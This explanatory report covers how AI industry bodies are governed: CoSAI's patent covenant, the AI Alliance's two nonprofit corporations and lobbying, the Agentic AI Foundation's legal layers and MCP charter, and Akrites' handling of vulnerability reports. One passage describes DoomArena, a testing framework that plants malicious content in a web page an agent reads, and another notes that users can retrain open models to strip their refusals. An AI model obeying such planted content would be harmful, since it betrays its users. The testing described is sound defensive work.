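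Wi-Fi and mobile-phone standards, which allow royalties, have led to many patent lawsuits, while the web's core protocols have led to relatively few. *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras, 2016) has a section on whether the internet differs in this respect. Royalty-free terms may explain the contrast by preventing disputes, but phone companies also own more valuable patents and depend more on the income from them.

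CoSAI's terms still leave some patents uncovered. A contributor without a board seat may own a patent on a part of the specification that someone else wrote, and outsiders have made no patent commitments. Technical Committee members must disclose any relevant company patents that their representatives know about, but OASIS only asks participants in Open Projects to do so. A company without a board seat could therefore contribute text that its patents don't cover and not disclose a patent it holds on another part of the specification.

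### What may put companies off

Clark reported in 2021 that some open-source developers were reluctant to agree to more than a sign-off certifying that they may submit their code. Linux kernel developers use such a sign-off in place of a CLA. Some hosts had already simplified their agreements in response, but OASIS was wary of following them too far because it needs clear records of every licence commitment. An engineer who wants to fix one paragraph may give up if their company's lawyers take a month to approve the entity CLA.

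The patent covenant is a bigger concern for companies that make money from licensing. The Community Specification License, a ready-made agreement for specification projects, lets participants declare particular patents that they will not license. CoSAI's covenant has no such option, so a board member that wants to protect one valuable patent has to leave the board. Patent policies can also affect who joins a standards body, which Contreras treats as a separate topic in a survey of research on these organisations.

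IBM and Microsoft, which both own many patents, joined despite these terms. Rudin also expects most patent commitments in standards work never to reach a court, and notes that there is little case law on their wording. But CoSAI's sponsors have given up little under these terms so far, because a paper does not trigger the covenant. A company with a valuable detection patent will face a harder choice if the board proposes a specification that can't be implemented without it.

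## The AI Alliance and its two nonprofit corporations

No foundation hosts the AI Alliance, although it is often listed beside CoSAI and OpenSSF. It has two nonprofit corporations, one for research and education and one for industry advocacy. It therefore had to arrange its own directors, policies and tax status, which a host would have supplied. It is separate from the similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA leads.

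### From launch to incorporation

IBM and Meta launched the Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 members, including Intel, AMD, Sony, Hugging Face and several universities. Weiss's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023) described it as an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which kept their best models closed. Darío Gil of IBM told Weiss that the members were still working out how to govern the group and might end up with an external nonprofit. EP&T's *International community forms AI Alliance* (2023) reported that the first plan was for a governing board and a technical oversight committee. An analyst in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* wondered whether the Alliance was an advocacy group, a standards body or a collaboration, and guessed that it might be all three.

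The Linux Foundation was a founding member of the AI Alliance. Its head, Jim Zemlin, said that the foundation would provide "a neutral home for essential elements of the AI ecosystem", according to TechRepublic's *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*, but the foundation never hosted the Alliance itself. In June 2025, when the Alliance had more than 180 members, it announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofit corporations, and said that this would help it run more projects and raise much more money. By July 2026 it had 205 member organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*.

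That announcement does not explain why the Alliance turned down a host, but there are two likely reasons. The first is that it disliked foundations' rules. On its GitHub page, the Alliance promises project leaders that they will not face "inflexible requirements for IP transfer and rule by committee", which sounds like a complaint about foundations, although it doesn't fit CoSAI well because contributors there keep ownership of their work. The second is that a host might have limited its lobbying. The Linux Foundation's board includes employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, who might not have welcomed a hosted project that campaigned against closed AI.

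### What each tax status allows

The research and education body falls under section 501(c)(3), and the trade association under section 501(c)(6), like OASIS and the Linux Foundation.

A 501(c)(3) charity may benefit a private company only incidentally. It could publish a free test for AI agents that IBM also finds useful, but it would risk its tax-exempt status if it built the test mainly to help IBM sell software. It may not support or oppose political candidates, and lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation, may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity that wants a clearer rule can choose a dollar limit on lobbying, which rises with its budget to at most $1 million a year. Explaining how open models work or sending comments to a government agency doesn't count toward that limit, but asking legislators to vote against a bill does.

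A 501(c)(6) organization can lobby without limit on matters that affect its members' common business interests. It may also support candidates, as long as that is not its main activity. US antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government together, so joint lobbying is legally safer for AI companies than joint decisions about products.

The two statuses also suit different kinds of funding. Donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, so a charity is better suited to receiving grants. A company can usually deduct its dues to a trade association as a business expense, but the AI Alliance warns members that they cannot deduct the share that pays for lobbying. A coalition that wants both to receive research grants and to lobby therefore has good reason to form two corporations. The association can help fund the charity, but the charity must not subsidise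 lobbying that it could not do itself.

In its June 2025 launch announcement, the AI Alliance (2025) called the charity a "registered 501(c)(3) organization". But in a November 2026 notice on its *Blogs* page, the Alliance said the charity's application to the Internal Revenue Service was still pending. It added that donors' deductions depend on the agency's approval and the date it takes effect.

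### The boards and Meta's empty seats

Anthony Annunziata, who runs IBM's work on open AI, was to chair both boards with an unnamed representative of Meta. The other directors came from smaller companies and research organisations, including Common Crawl, which collects web pages that many developers use for training, and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. A separate steering committee, with representatives of 20 member organisations, oversees the projects.

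The boards have changed a good deal since then.

| Date | Research and education body, 501(c)(3) | Trade association, 501(c)(6) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; Meta and ETH Zurich seats unfilled | IBM, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; Meta seat unfilled |
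| June 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
| August 2026 | IBM (chair), Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun | IBM |
| November 2026 | Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun | Nobody listed |

In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seat on each board as "To be announced". By June the AI Alliance had removed both seats from the page. Annunziata was the only association director listed in August, and by 29 November he was no longer listed for either board. The AI Alliance gives no reason on its site for any of these changes. A corporation normally needs directors, so the association's empty list probably means the page is out of date or a change is under way.

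LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs, is the Alliance's chief science advisor. The page lists him under the charity's board heading, but it introduces board members and the science advisor together, so he may not be a director.

Meta is still a member, and the association's website lists it second, after IBM. The project list still includes Llama Stack, a set of tools built around Meta's Llama models. But Meta has moved towards closed models, and its interests now match those of a group that campaigns for open models less closely than they did in 2023. That may explain the empty seats, although the Alliance has not said so. In February 2026, while those seats were empty, Meta became a premier sponsor of CoSAI, which takes no position on whether models should be open.

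Both bodies have also changed names. The charity began as the Open AI Research and Education Lab and is now the AI Alliance Community. The association began as the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association. Its current pages use four different names for it: the AI Alliance Association, the Open Source AI Association, the AI Alliance Industry Association and the AI Alliance Innovation Association.

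### Which rules are new and which are borrowed

The Alliance wrote its own rules for admitting members and projects but took most of its legal terms from elsewhere.

| Subject | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | By invitation, on four criteria | The Alliance |
| Projects | Two classes, Core and Supported | The Alliance |
| Code | Apache 2.0 licence | Apache Software Foundation |
| Documents | CC BY 4.0 licence | Creative Commons |
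| Data | CDLA-Permissive 2.0 licence | Linux Foundation |
| Right to contribute | Developer Certificate of Origin | Linux kernel developers |
| Conduct | Four penalties, from a private warning to a permanent ban | BigCode, the Contributor Covenant and Mozilla |

Only organisations can be members. An applicant must first have a web meeting with the Alliance and can apply only if invited afterwards (AI Alliance, *How does an organization apply for membership?*). The four membership criteria are agreement with the open-source mission, a commitment of resources, a contribution to diversity, and influence, which means helping the Alliance "influence and lead" (AI Alliance, *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*). These criteria have barely changed since the Alliance published an early explanatory page, *Open innovation in AI is essential*.

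These rules give the Alliance much more discretion than the Linux Foundation, whose antitrust policy requires it to admit any qualified applicant on reasonable terms. A rejected company would find it hard to prove that it had enough influence. This discretion matters most if the association writes standards, as it says it will, because US law protects standards bodies that are open to interested parties. Individuals can join the Alliance's working groups and contribute code without being members, which reduces the problem but gives them no say in who runs the Alliance.

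Joining the Community is free, but members are expected to contribute people, software or other resources to at least one project. The association charges members between $1,250 and $75,000 a year, according to the AI Alliance. Association members automatically belong to the Community.

The Alliance also publishes its own Competition Law Guidelines, because its members include direct competitors such as Intel and AMD and no host's antitrust policy covers its meetings.

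The licences in the table come from the contribution rules in the AI Alliance's *AIA NAIRR Pilot*, a repository for the Alliance's work with a US programme that gives researchers access to AI resources. CoSAI uses the same licences for code and documents but adds patent promises for its specifications. The Developer Certificate of Origin, the sign-off that kernel developers use, contains no patent promise, so under those terms alone the Alliance's guides carry the same patent risk as CoSAI's papers.

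The Alliance owns and manages Core projects, and offers them computing power, fundraising and legal help. A member organisation owns and manages each Supported project. Both kinds must meet minimum requirements on transparency, conduct, permissive licensing and openness to contributors. Member ownership is quick and suits a company that wants publicity without giving up control. But a rival that builds on a Supported project has to trust the project's owner, which is the problem neutral hosting is meant to solve.

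### Safety and security tools

Most of the Alliance's safety work helps businesses test applications built on AI models. Traditional software tests rely on getting the same output every time, but a generative model can answer the same question in different ways. The project Testing Generative AI Agent Applications adapts evaluation methods so that a bank, for example, can check whether its chatbot still follows the bank's rules when the wording of the chatbot's answers changes. Two companion projects, Evaluation Is for Everyone and the Evaluation Reference Stack, help developers find and run suitable safety tests. The Alliance's *Our work* page also lists a beginner's guide to trust and safety and a guide to securing agents' MCP connections.

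The most direct security work on the Alliance's July 2025 project list was DoomArena, a framework for attacking AI agents in simulations. A tester first decides which parts of the system an attacker could control, such as a web page the agent reads, then picks an attack from a library and defines what would count as success. DoomArena inserts the malicious content while the agent works and checks the result, so the tester can compare defences and see how much each interferes with the agent's ordinary tasks. The list also included IBM's evaluation library unitxt and a project that ranked safety priorities in healthcare, finance, education and law. None of the three is on the November 2026 list.

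These tools address real problems, but there is little public evidence of wide use. In March 2026 the repository for the application-testing project had six stars and 48 open issues, and its maintainers wanted help with 22 of them. The tools also mainly test whether a finished application behaves properly. A hospital could use them to check its appointment assistant, but they would not show whether a new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

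### Lobbying for open models

In 2024 the AI Alliance opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models, because it thought the bill would place undue burdens on open-source development. The governor vetoed the bill that September. The Alliance also welcomed a federal report that advised against restricting open model weights "at this time" but recommended that the government monitor the risks.

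The AI Alliance's main argument concerns marginal risk, the extra danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. In 2024 it asked regulators to base their rules on independent research into that risk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. When the US standards agency NIST drafted guidance on misuse, the Alliance asked it to adopt the same test. The Alliance also objected that developers had no established safety protocols to follow for some of the risks in the draft, and recommended research to develop such protocols.

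Marginal risk is a sensible test, since banning a model achieves little if the same information is easy to find online. The Alliance's own standard would also support restricting a model if researchers showed that it gave novices substantial new help with a weapon. But someone has to measure the added danger, and a group that lobbies for open release has an interest in the result.

The association is open about that interest, warning on its website that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Through 2027, it plans to run a publicity campaign, brief Congress and propose a policy framework for AI. Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers this policy work, and Gold members can vote for committee members.

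### Can an advocate be a neutral host?

The AI Alliance holds that openness makes AI safer. In its Open Innovation Principles, it argues that developers should let outsiders examine models and data where possible, and that everyone in the supply chain shares responsibility for safety. It encourages developers to choose the highest level of openness that suits their project, so a developer could withhold a dangerous model without contradicting the principles.

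This answer is convincing for many ordinary flaws, because outside researchers can find bias, bugs and weak defences more easily when they can inspect a model. It is less convincing for severe misuse, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights, and users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. The principles set no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

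The separation between the two corporations offers only limited reassurance. The Community can do research without taking instructions from the lobbyists, but the two bodies share staff and fundraising targets, and Annunziata sat on both boards until at least August 2026. Their five joint targets for 2026 cover money, computing power, organisations, contributors and the size of the network, and none concerns safety.

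The Alliance's origins also make neutrality harder. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* reports that at its launch it shared no members with the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July. Developers of closed models could still use an Alliance test for hijacked agents, since they can read the code and judge it. They would have less reason to let the Alliance lead a study of whether open weights are too dangerous, and developers of open models would likewise distrust such a study if OpenAI ran it.

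The Alliance may soon face that question about a model of its own. In April 2026 it launched Project Tapestry, a platform on which organisations in different countries can jointly train frontier open models while keeping local control, and in September it announced the project's first milestone. If Tapestry produces a model that gives dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology, the Alliance will have to decide whether to publish the weights while its sister corporation lobbies for the freedom to publish them.

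## Charters, series companies and steering committees at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), like OpenSSF, is a directed fund of the Linux Foundation. Despite its name, it did not form a corporation, whereas the AI Alliance formed two. AAIF supports open-source projects that mostly help AI agents use tools, data and one another. Many Linux Foundation projects are set up the same way, so AAIF is a good example of how they work.

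### Founders, members and projects

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded AAIF on 9 December 2025, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which already had more than 10,000 published servers. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for building and running agents on a user's own computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for text files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a particular software project, which more than 60,000 projects had already adopted.

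The three founders became the platinum members, the highest class, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. AAIF started with 49 members and had 305 by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its members include Huawei and Ant Group, so Chinese technology companies have a larger role in AAIF than in CoSAI. NIST joined in the autumn of 2026 as a non-voting associate.

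AAIF had ten projects by then. Anthropic had added Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that an agent can load when it needs them, and OpenAI had added Open Responses, a common way for applications to send requests to different companies' models. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, which developers use to build simulated environments for training agents. On the same day, AAIF announced that Alibaba had contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code in isolation. The other three new projects were Agent Router, agentgateway and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks.

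### Three legal layers

A company that joins AAIF deals with three legal layers, although it may notice only one of them.

| Layer | Legal form | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Nonprofit corporation | Signs contracts, employs staff and holds the money |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Directed fund | Collects dues and decides how to spend them |
| Model Context Protocol | A series of LF Projects, LLC | Develops the protocol and its code |

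Anthropic described AAIF as a directed fund when it donated MCP. The Linux Foundation uses standard paperwork for these funds. Its 2018 agreement for a project that tests the Linux kernel, *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, gives the fund the job of raising, budgeting and spending money to support the technical project. A company had to belong to the Linux Foundation before it could join the fund. The more recent *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, for a group that helps financial companies patch software, has much the same wording. The fund's governing board may amend its charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval.

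KernelCI's fund supports one project, while AAIF's supports ten. In that respect AAIF is more like FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for financial software. Under the FINOS charter (2024), one fund supports many technical projects, each with its own charter. A dispute over how one project accepts code therefore doesn't have to involve the board that funds the project.

Keeping a project's legal home separate from its funding also makes the project easier to move. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. A2A did not join AAIF until August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Because the project moved within the Linux Foundation, its host stayed the same.

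### What a series owns

LF Projects, LLC, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation, is a Delaware series LLC. This kind of limited liability company is divided into separate series that can each hold one project's assets and liabilities. MCP's formal name is "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC". A new series needs an agreement and separate records but not a new corporation with its own directors, which saves a great deal of work for a host with many projects. In about 2022, the Linux Foundation managed assets for more than 980 projects, including over 700 trademark registrations and applications and more than 1,000 internet domains.

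A series may own little. MCP's contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it to everyone. The Linux Foundation holds the fund's money. When a project joins, its founders normally sign an agreement transferring its trademarks and accounts to the Linux Foundation or LF Projects, according to a 2020 draft from LF AI & Data, a sister fund to AAIF. Under the usual charter, LF Projects holds the trademarks for the project's benefit, and the project keeps its code-hosting accounts, social media accounts and domain names.

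The trademark matters most for neutrality. Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy MCP's code and develop a competing version, but not call it MCP. If Anthropic still owned the name, it could decide which version was official.

Each series also has a Series Manager, whose role comes from an agreement with LF Projects. The manager handles the legal entity, while the project's engineers run the technical work. KernelCI's *Technical Charter* (2026) makes the steering committee responsible for coordinating with the manager when problems arise.

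### How far the liability wall has been tested

If a company won $2 million from the MCP series in a trademark dispute, it could collect from that series. Under Delaware law, other projects' series would be protected only if LF Projects' operating agreement established this limit on liability, its records accounted for each series' assets separately, and its public certificate of formation gave notice of the limit.

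Delaware has allowed series companies since 1996, but courts have decided few cases about them, and most of those concern property or investments. In *Alphonse v. Arch Bay Holdings* (2013), a Louisiana homeowner sued the parent company over a foreclosure by one of its series. The trial court dismissed the claim because it treated the series as separate under Delaware law. A federal appeals court sent the question back to the trial court, since the rules for a company's internal affairs do not automatically govern a claim by an outsider. The Linux Foundation is headquartered in California, which does not let companies formed there create series, so a lawsuit there could raise the same question.

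The liability shield between series also has limits regardless of how courts view Delaware law. It doesn't protect engineers or their employers from claims over their own conduct. It may not protect the Linux Foundation either, if a volunteer appeared to speak for the foundation as well as the project, as the committee volunteers did in *Hydrolevel*. And because a series has few assets, a plaintiff who wanted damages would probably look for a richer defendant. The series structure is most useful for protecting each project from the others' debts.

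### MCP's charter, clause by clause

Linux Foundation projects normally adopt a technical charter based on a common template. The charters of KernelCI, FD.IO (a networking project) and ACRN (software for running several operating systems on one device) closely resemble one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead has a governance document on its website, in a style closer to that of a programming-language community. It has similar legal clauses to those charters but different decision-making rules.

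| Subject | MCP | Usual Linux Foundation charter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and scope | No clause | A stated mission and list of covered work |
| Technical leadership | Core maintainers, with two lead maintainers above them | Technical steering committee |
| Ordinary decisions | Core maintainers vote; a lead maintainer may veto | Majority vote, with half the members as a quorum |
| Deadlock | Lead maintainers have the last word | Any voting member may ask the Series Manager for help |
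| Licences | Apache 2.0 for code and specifications; CC BY 4.0 for other documents | An open-source licence for code; usually CC BY 4.0 for documents |
| Contributor sign-off | Not mentioned | Required |
| Trademarks | LF Projects' policy | LF Projects owns the marks and sets the policy |
| Amendment | Two-thirds of core maintainers, then LF Projects | Two-thirds of the steering committee, then LF Projects |

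**Mission and scope.** KernelCI's charter commits the project to improving the quality, security and stability of the Linux kernel. ACRN Project's *Technical Charter* (2018) leaves the project's goals to a description in the code repository, which engineers can edit more easily than a charter. MCP's document doesn't set a scope. CoSAI can narrow the scope of its standards but never widen it, whereas MCP's maintainers can take the protocol into a new area whenever they agree to. They did this in January 2026 with MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display dashboards and forms inside a chat. Because the maintainers have this freedom, a company joining MCP can't know in advance what subjects the project will cover.

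Ordinary maintainers look after one area, such as the documentation or the code for a particular programming language. Core maintainers decide the project's direction, appoint and remove maintainers, and can overrule them by majority vote. Lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers and can veto any decision by either group. The document compares the role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking open-source term for a founder who makes the final decisions. In early December 2026, the lead maintainers were David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created MCP, and Den Delimarsky. Six other people were core maintainers.

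These positions belong to individuals and have no term limit, so an engineer who changes jobs keeps the position. Agent2Agent (A2A) instead gives its eight steering committee seats to named companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. AAIF said in its announcement about A2A that the whole set of agent technologies is now "governed in the same way". That is true of the host's policies, but the projects differ in who makes the technical decisions. Individual seats let a project choose its best engineers, but MCP's rules don't limit how many of them may work for one company. A2A's company seats ensure that no single employer dominates.

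MCP's Steering Group consists of all its maintainers, but the core maintainers do most of what a technical steering committee does elsewhere. They meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Maintainers must record decisions and the discussion behind them on a shared Discord chat server. Under MCP's rules, notes on proposals "should" be public, but private channels are also allowed. An outsider would find this record harder to search than CoSAI's public archives, but the maintainers can discuss an unpatched flaw in private without breaking the rules.

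The core maintainers may approve exceptions to the two standard licences. The usual charter also allows exceptions but requires a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a few engineers to admit code on terms that other users cannot accept.

**Contributor sign-off.** The usual charter requires every code contribution to carry a Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to the description of the change, certifying that they wrote the code, or received it under a suitable licence, and may submit it. The Linux kernel adopted this in 2004, after SCO sued IBM over code it said IBM had improperly put into Linux. A sign-off takes seconds, and software can automatically reject a change that lacks one. It is much less burdensome than CoSAI's contributor licence agreements, but an engineer can easily add the line without asking their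 employer, who may own the code.

MCP's governance document doesn't mention a sign-off. Contributions still come in under Apache 2.0, so users have a licence. But they may lack a signed statement that the contributor had the right to grant that licence, which would help if the contributor's employer later objected.

Only a lead maintainer may propose a change to MCP's governance. The core maintainers then have at least five days to comment before a recorded vote. With eight core maintainers, including the two leads, six must agree. The six who are not leads have enough votes to pass a proposal but cannot make one, so it is very hard to reduce the lead maintainers' powers without their consent.

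### Which powers the host keeps

LF Projects must approve any amendment to MCP's governance, even a unanimous one. It has the same power over ordinary charters, and it writes the trademark and conduct policies that projects must follow. Participants must also follow the host's antitrust rules. Under FD.IO Project's *Technical Charter* (2017), LF Projects must publish most policy changes at least 30 days before they take effect, but it can change its trademark policy immediately. The Series Manager must approve any code of conduct that a project writes for itself.

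ACRN's charter is also subject to the agreement that created its series, so a contributor who reads only the charter won't see all the rules. None of these clauses gives the host a vote on technical questions, but the host can refuse a change in who decides them. Its ownership of the project's name gives it more practical power than the other provisions combined, because a project that left without permission would need a new name.

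These arrangements serve a legitimate purpose, because a host that owned a trademark but couldn't stop one company from taking over the project would be of little use to the other companies. The host's approval would be most valuable if, for example, MCP's maintainers voted to reserve all future lead positions for Anthropic's employees.

### Who controls the money and who controls the code

On the day AAIF began, Model Context Protocol (2025) told developers that AAIF's governing board would decide on investments, the budget, member recruitment and new projects, while each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work. Under this division, MCP's maintainers could ask for a security audit, but the board would decide whether to pay for it, and the maintainers would decide whether to adopt the auditor's design.

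AAIF's Technical Committee sits between the board and the projects. It sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, but does not run MCP or goose. David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed one committee member from each of the eight platinum companies. He adds that the committee meets every two weeks and that anyone may watch live or see a recording. The board also created seven working groups, on subjects including security and privacy, identity and trust, and regulation. These groups can send proposals to the board and the committee, but a change to MCP must still go through MCP's own process.

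The division is less complete in practice because some people hold roles on both sides. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Nick Cooper of OpenAI as a board member and a core maintainer of MCP. Soria Parra chairs the Technical Committee and is a lead maintainer of MCP. They are obvious choices because few people know the technology as well, and the overlap helps the board understand what it is funding. But if a rival protocol applied to join, the committee considering it would be chaired by a lead maintainer of MCP.

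### A security change and the admission of projects

MCP's maintainers have had to deal with a weakness in how applications request access to a user's accounts. The usual system, OAuth, lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. A developer normally registers an application with a service in advance and specifies where the service should send the permission. MCP applications often connect to services where they aren't registered, so an attacker can pose as a trusted application and trick the user into granting access.

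A proposal called SEP-991 lets an application identify itself with a web address. The address leads to a short file listing the application's name and the addresses where it may receive permission. The service that grants permission fetches the file and sends permission only to those addresses, so an attacker who merely copies the application's name does not receive it. The protection is weaker for programs on a user's own computer, because a malicious program there can listen at the same local address.

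The maintainers included SEP-991 in the version of MCP released on 25 November 2025. Three months later, Nalley still described it as a proposed solution, perhaps because few services had adopted it. With SEP-991, engineers settled a security question through the project's own process. It is a poor test of AAIF's division of powers, though, because AAIF was founded two weeks after the release.

MCP Apps is a somewhat better test because it became official on 26 January 2026, when the board was already in place. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the proposal in November, together with the developers of an earlier community project, so Nalley's claim that the move to AAIF made their collaboration possible gives AAIF too much credit. Neutral hosting may still have made OpenAI more comfortable about building the extension into ChatGPT.

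The board has more power over admitting projects, which involves both money and technology. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's rules, a project needs votes from at least five of the Technical Committee's eight members, a majority of the whole committee. The board then makes the final decision. The applicant's employer doesn't have to be a member, and acceptance doesn't bring a board seat. A rejected project can reapply after three months if it has made real progress. An accepted project goes through a process to bring it into line with Linux Foundation standards, according to the foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*.

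One admitted project is agentgateway, which directs traffic between agents and tools and enforces rules about what may pass. It had more than 300 contributors from over 60 organisations when it announced its admission in June 2026 (agentgateway, 2026). Soria Parra welcomed it for filling a gap in agent infrastructure.

Smaller projects had a harder time getting in because the entry rules required production use "at a wide scale". Manik Surtani, AAIF's chief technology officer and the former head of open-source work at Block, described in *Catch Them Early* (2026) turning away useful software that had one maintainer or only a couple of serious users. He traced the rule to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a Linux Foundation group that began in 2015 with Kubernetes, a mature system for running software across many computers. AAIF had copied the rule even though agents were a much younger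 technology.

The board and the Technical Committee jointly approved a new first stage, called Sandbox. To enter, a project needs working code, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a good argument that the world needs it. It gets basic infrastructure and a neutral home but no funding, marketing or security scanning. AAIF checks its progress after six months. If the project has not applied for the next stage, Growth, after twelve months, the committee will discuss archiving it. Growth requires two unconnected organisations to use the software in production and at least two organisations to have contributed code over six months. It also requires a written plan that a committee member accepts.

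Judging whether software is mature is a technical matter, but the board took part in the decision because each new project may eventually need money and staff. Both bodies represent largely the same companies, so their agreement is a weaker check than it looks. Skipping security scanning at the Sandbox stage saves work but is questionable, since young projects with one maintainer are often the easiest to attack. Surtani invited criticism of the twelve-month deadline and promised to publish how many projects AAIF accepts, promotes and archives each year.

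### The Joint Development Foundation

Apache 2.0 works well for MCP's code but less well for its specification, because its patent licence may not protect a company that reads the specification and writes its own program. Rudin uses A2A as a case study in a chapter on the pitfalls of patent policy, then discusses misapplied open-source licences. The risk is probably small as long as the main contributors want everyone to adopt the protocol. It would grow if one of them lost interest in MCP and sold its patents.

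Projects that mainly produce a specification can instead use the Joint Development Foundation, a nonprofit that joined the Linux Foundation's family in 2018 and offers ready-made agreements for writing standards. It has its own Delaware series company, so a standards group can start without incorporating. Participants form working groups, each with a charter that defines its scope and specifies copyright and patent terms chosen from a menu. Most of the patent options are royalty-free, and some, unlike CoSAI's covenant, let a participant exclude a particular patent by giving notice before a deadline.

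The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, took this route in 2021. It writes a specification for attaching a signed history to a photograph or video, so that viewers can check whether AI created or altered it. Camera makers and software companies each build their own products from the specification, so a code licence gives too little protection.

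The Joint Development Foundation can also submit finished specifications to the international standards body ISO through a fast procedure. SPDX, a format for listing the components in a piece of software, became an ISO standard this way in 2021. ISO status helps with governments that prefer or require international standards when buying technology.

MCP would gain clearer patent promises if it moved its specification there or adopted the lighter Community Specification License. But its maintainers would have to persuade past contributors to accept new terms, and future contributors might need a lawyer's approval before proposing a change. That could be a serious obstacle for a protocol that engineers revise several times a year. The maintainers could instead put only the stable parts, such as the authorisation rules, through the formal process and leave the rest where it is.

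## Confidential vulnerability reports at Akrites

Akrites can't do most of its work in public, as the Agentic AI Foundation and CoSAI do, because it handles flaws in open-source software that attackers may not know about yet. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June 2026 to coordinate repairs after AI models became very good at finding such flaws. The Linux Foundation (2026) names 19 founders, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, two banks, two telecoms companies and several security vendors. Alpha-Omega, a fund for security work at open-source organisations, agreed to provide the first money.

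### More real flaws than maintainers can fix

In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were worthless and written by AI. By the spring the reports were much better, which made them harder to deal with because a maintainer can't dismiss a report of a genuine flaw. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, dates the change to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

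In May Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70.

Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months. Robinson estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Removing them still leaves most of the work. If the same share of OpenSSL's messages were duplicates, the team would still have nearly 50 a month to handle after removing them, more than five times the old number.

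In the launch announcement, Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs said that under 5 per cent of the thousands of recently validated open-source flaws had been patched. Endor Labs is a security company and a founder of Akrites, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but the figure fits what maintainers describe.

### From report to patch

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to check a free software library for opening compressed files. The model finds a flaw that lets a specially made file take over the computer that opens it. Without a coordinator, the bank would email the library's maintainer, who might already have several reports of the same flaw from other companies, some with conflicting patches.

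If the bank sends the report to Akrites instead, a shared response team first checks whether it already has the flaw on file. Comparing the wording of reports isn't enough, because one AI model may describe a memory error where another describes the same flaw as a missing check on the file's size. The team then confirms that the flaw is real, adds information and prepares a patch. Francis Perron, who directs the team, described this as the default sequence before any disclosure, with exceptions where a project works differently (Perron (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a thread on the oss-security mailing list).

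The library's maintainer should therefore receive a checked report with a proposed fix. Perron also promised to try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes, and to use the reporting channels that bigger projects already have. Early involvement matters because an outsider's patch can fix the flaw but break something else. The maintainer still has to review the patch, so Akrites can reduce the work for each flaw but not eliminate it.

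Everyone who distributes the library then needs the fix at about the same time. If one distributor published it early, an attacker could compare the old and new code, work out the flaw and attack the other distributors' users. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) gives this as the reason for embargoes that cover several vendors.

Makers of Linux and similar operating systems already have a private mailing list, the distros list, where projects share fixes shortly before publishing them. One participant in the oss-security thread worried that Akrites would duplicate it. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle replied that the list handles only the last stage, after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw. He hoped Akrites would use the list instead of creating another forum, and Perron answered that his team was already looking into it.

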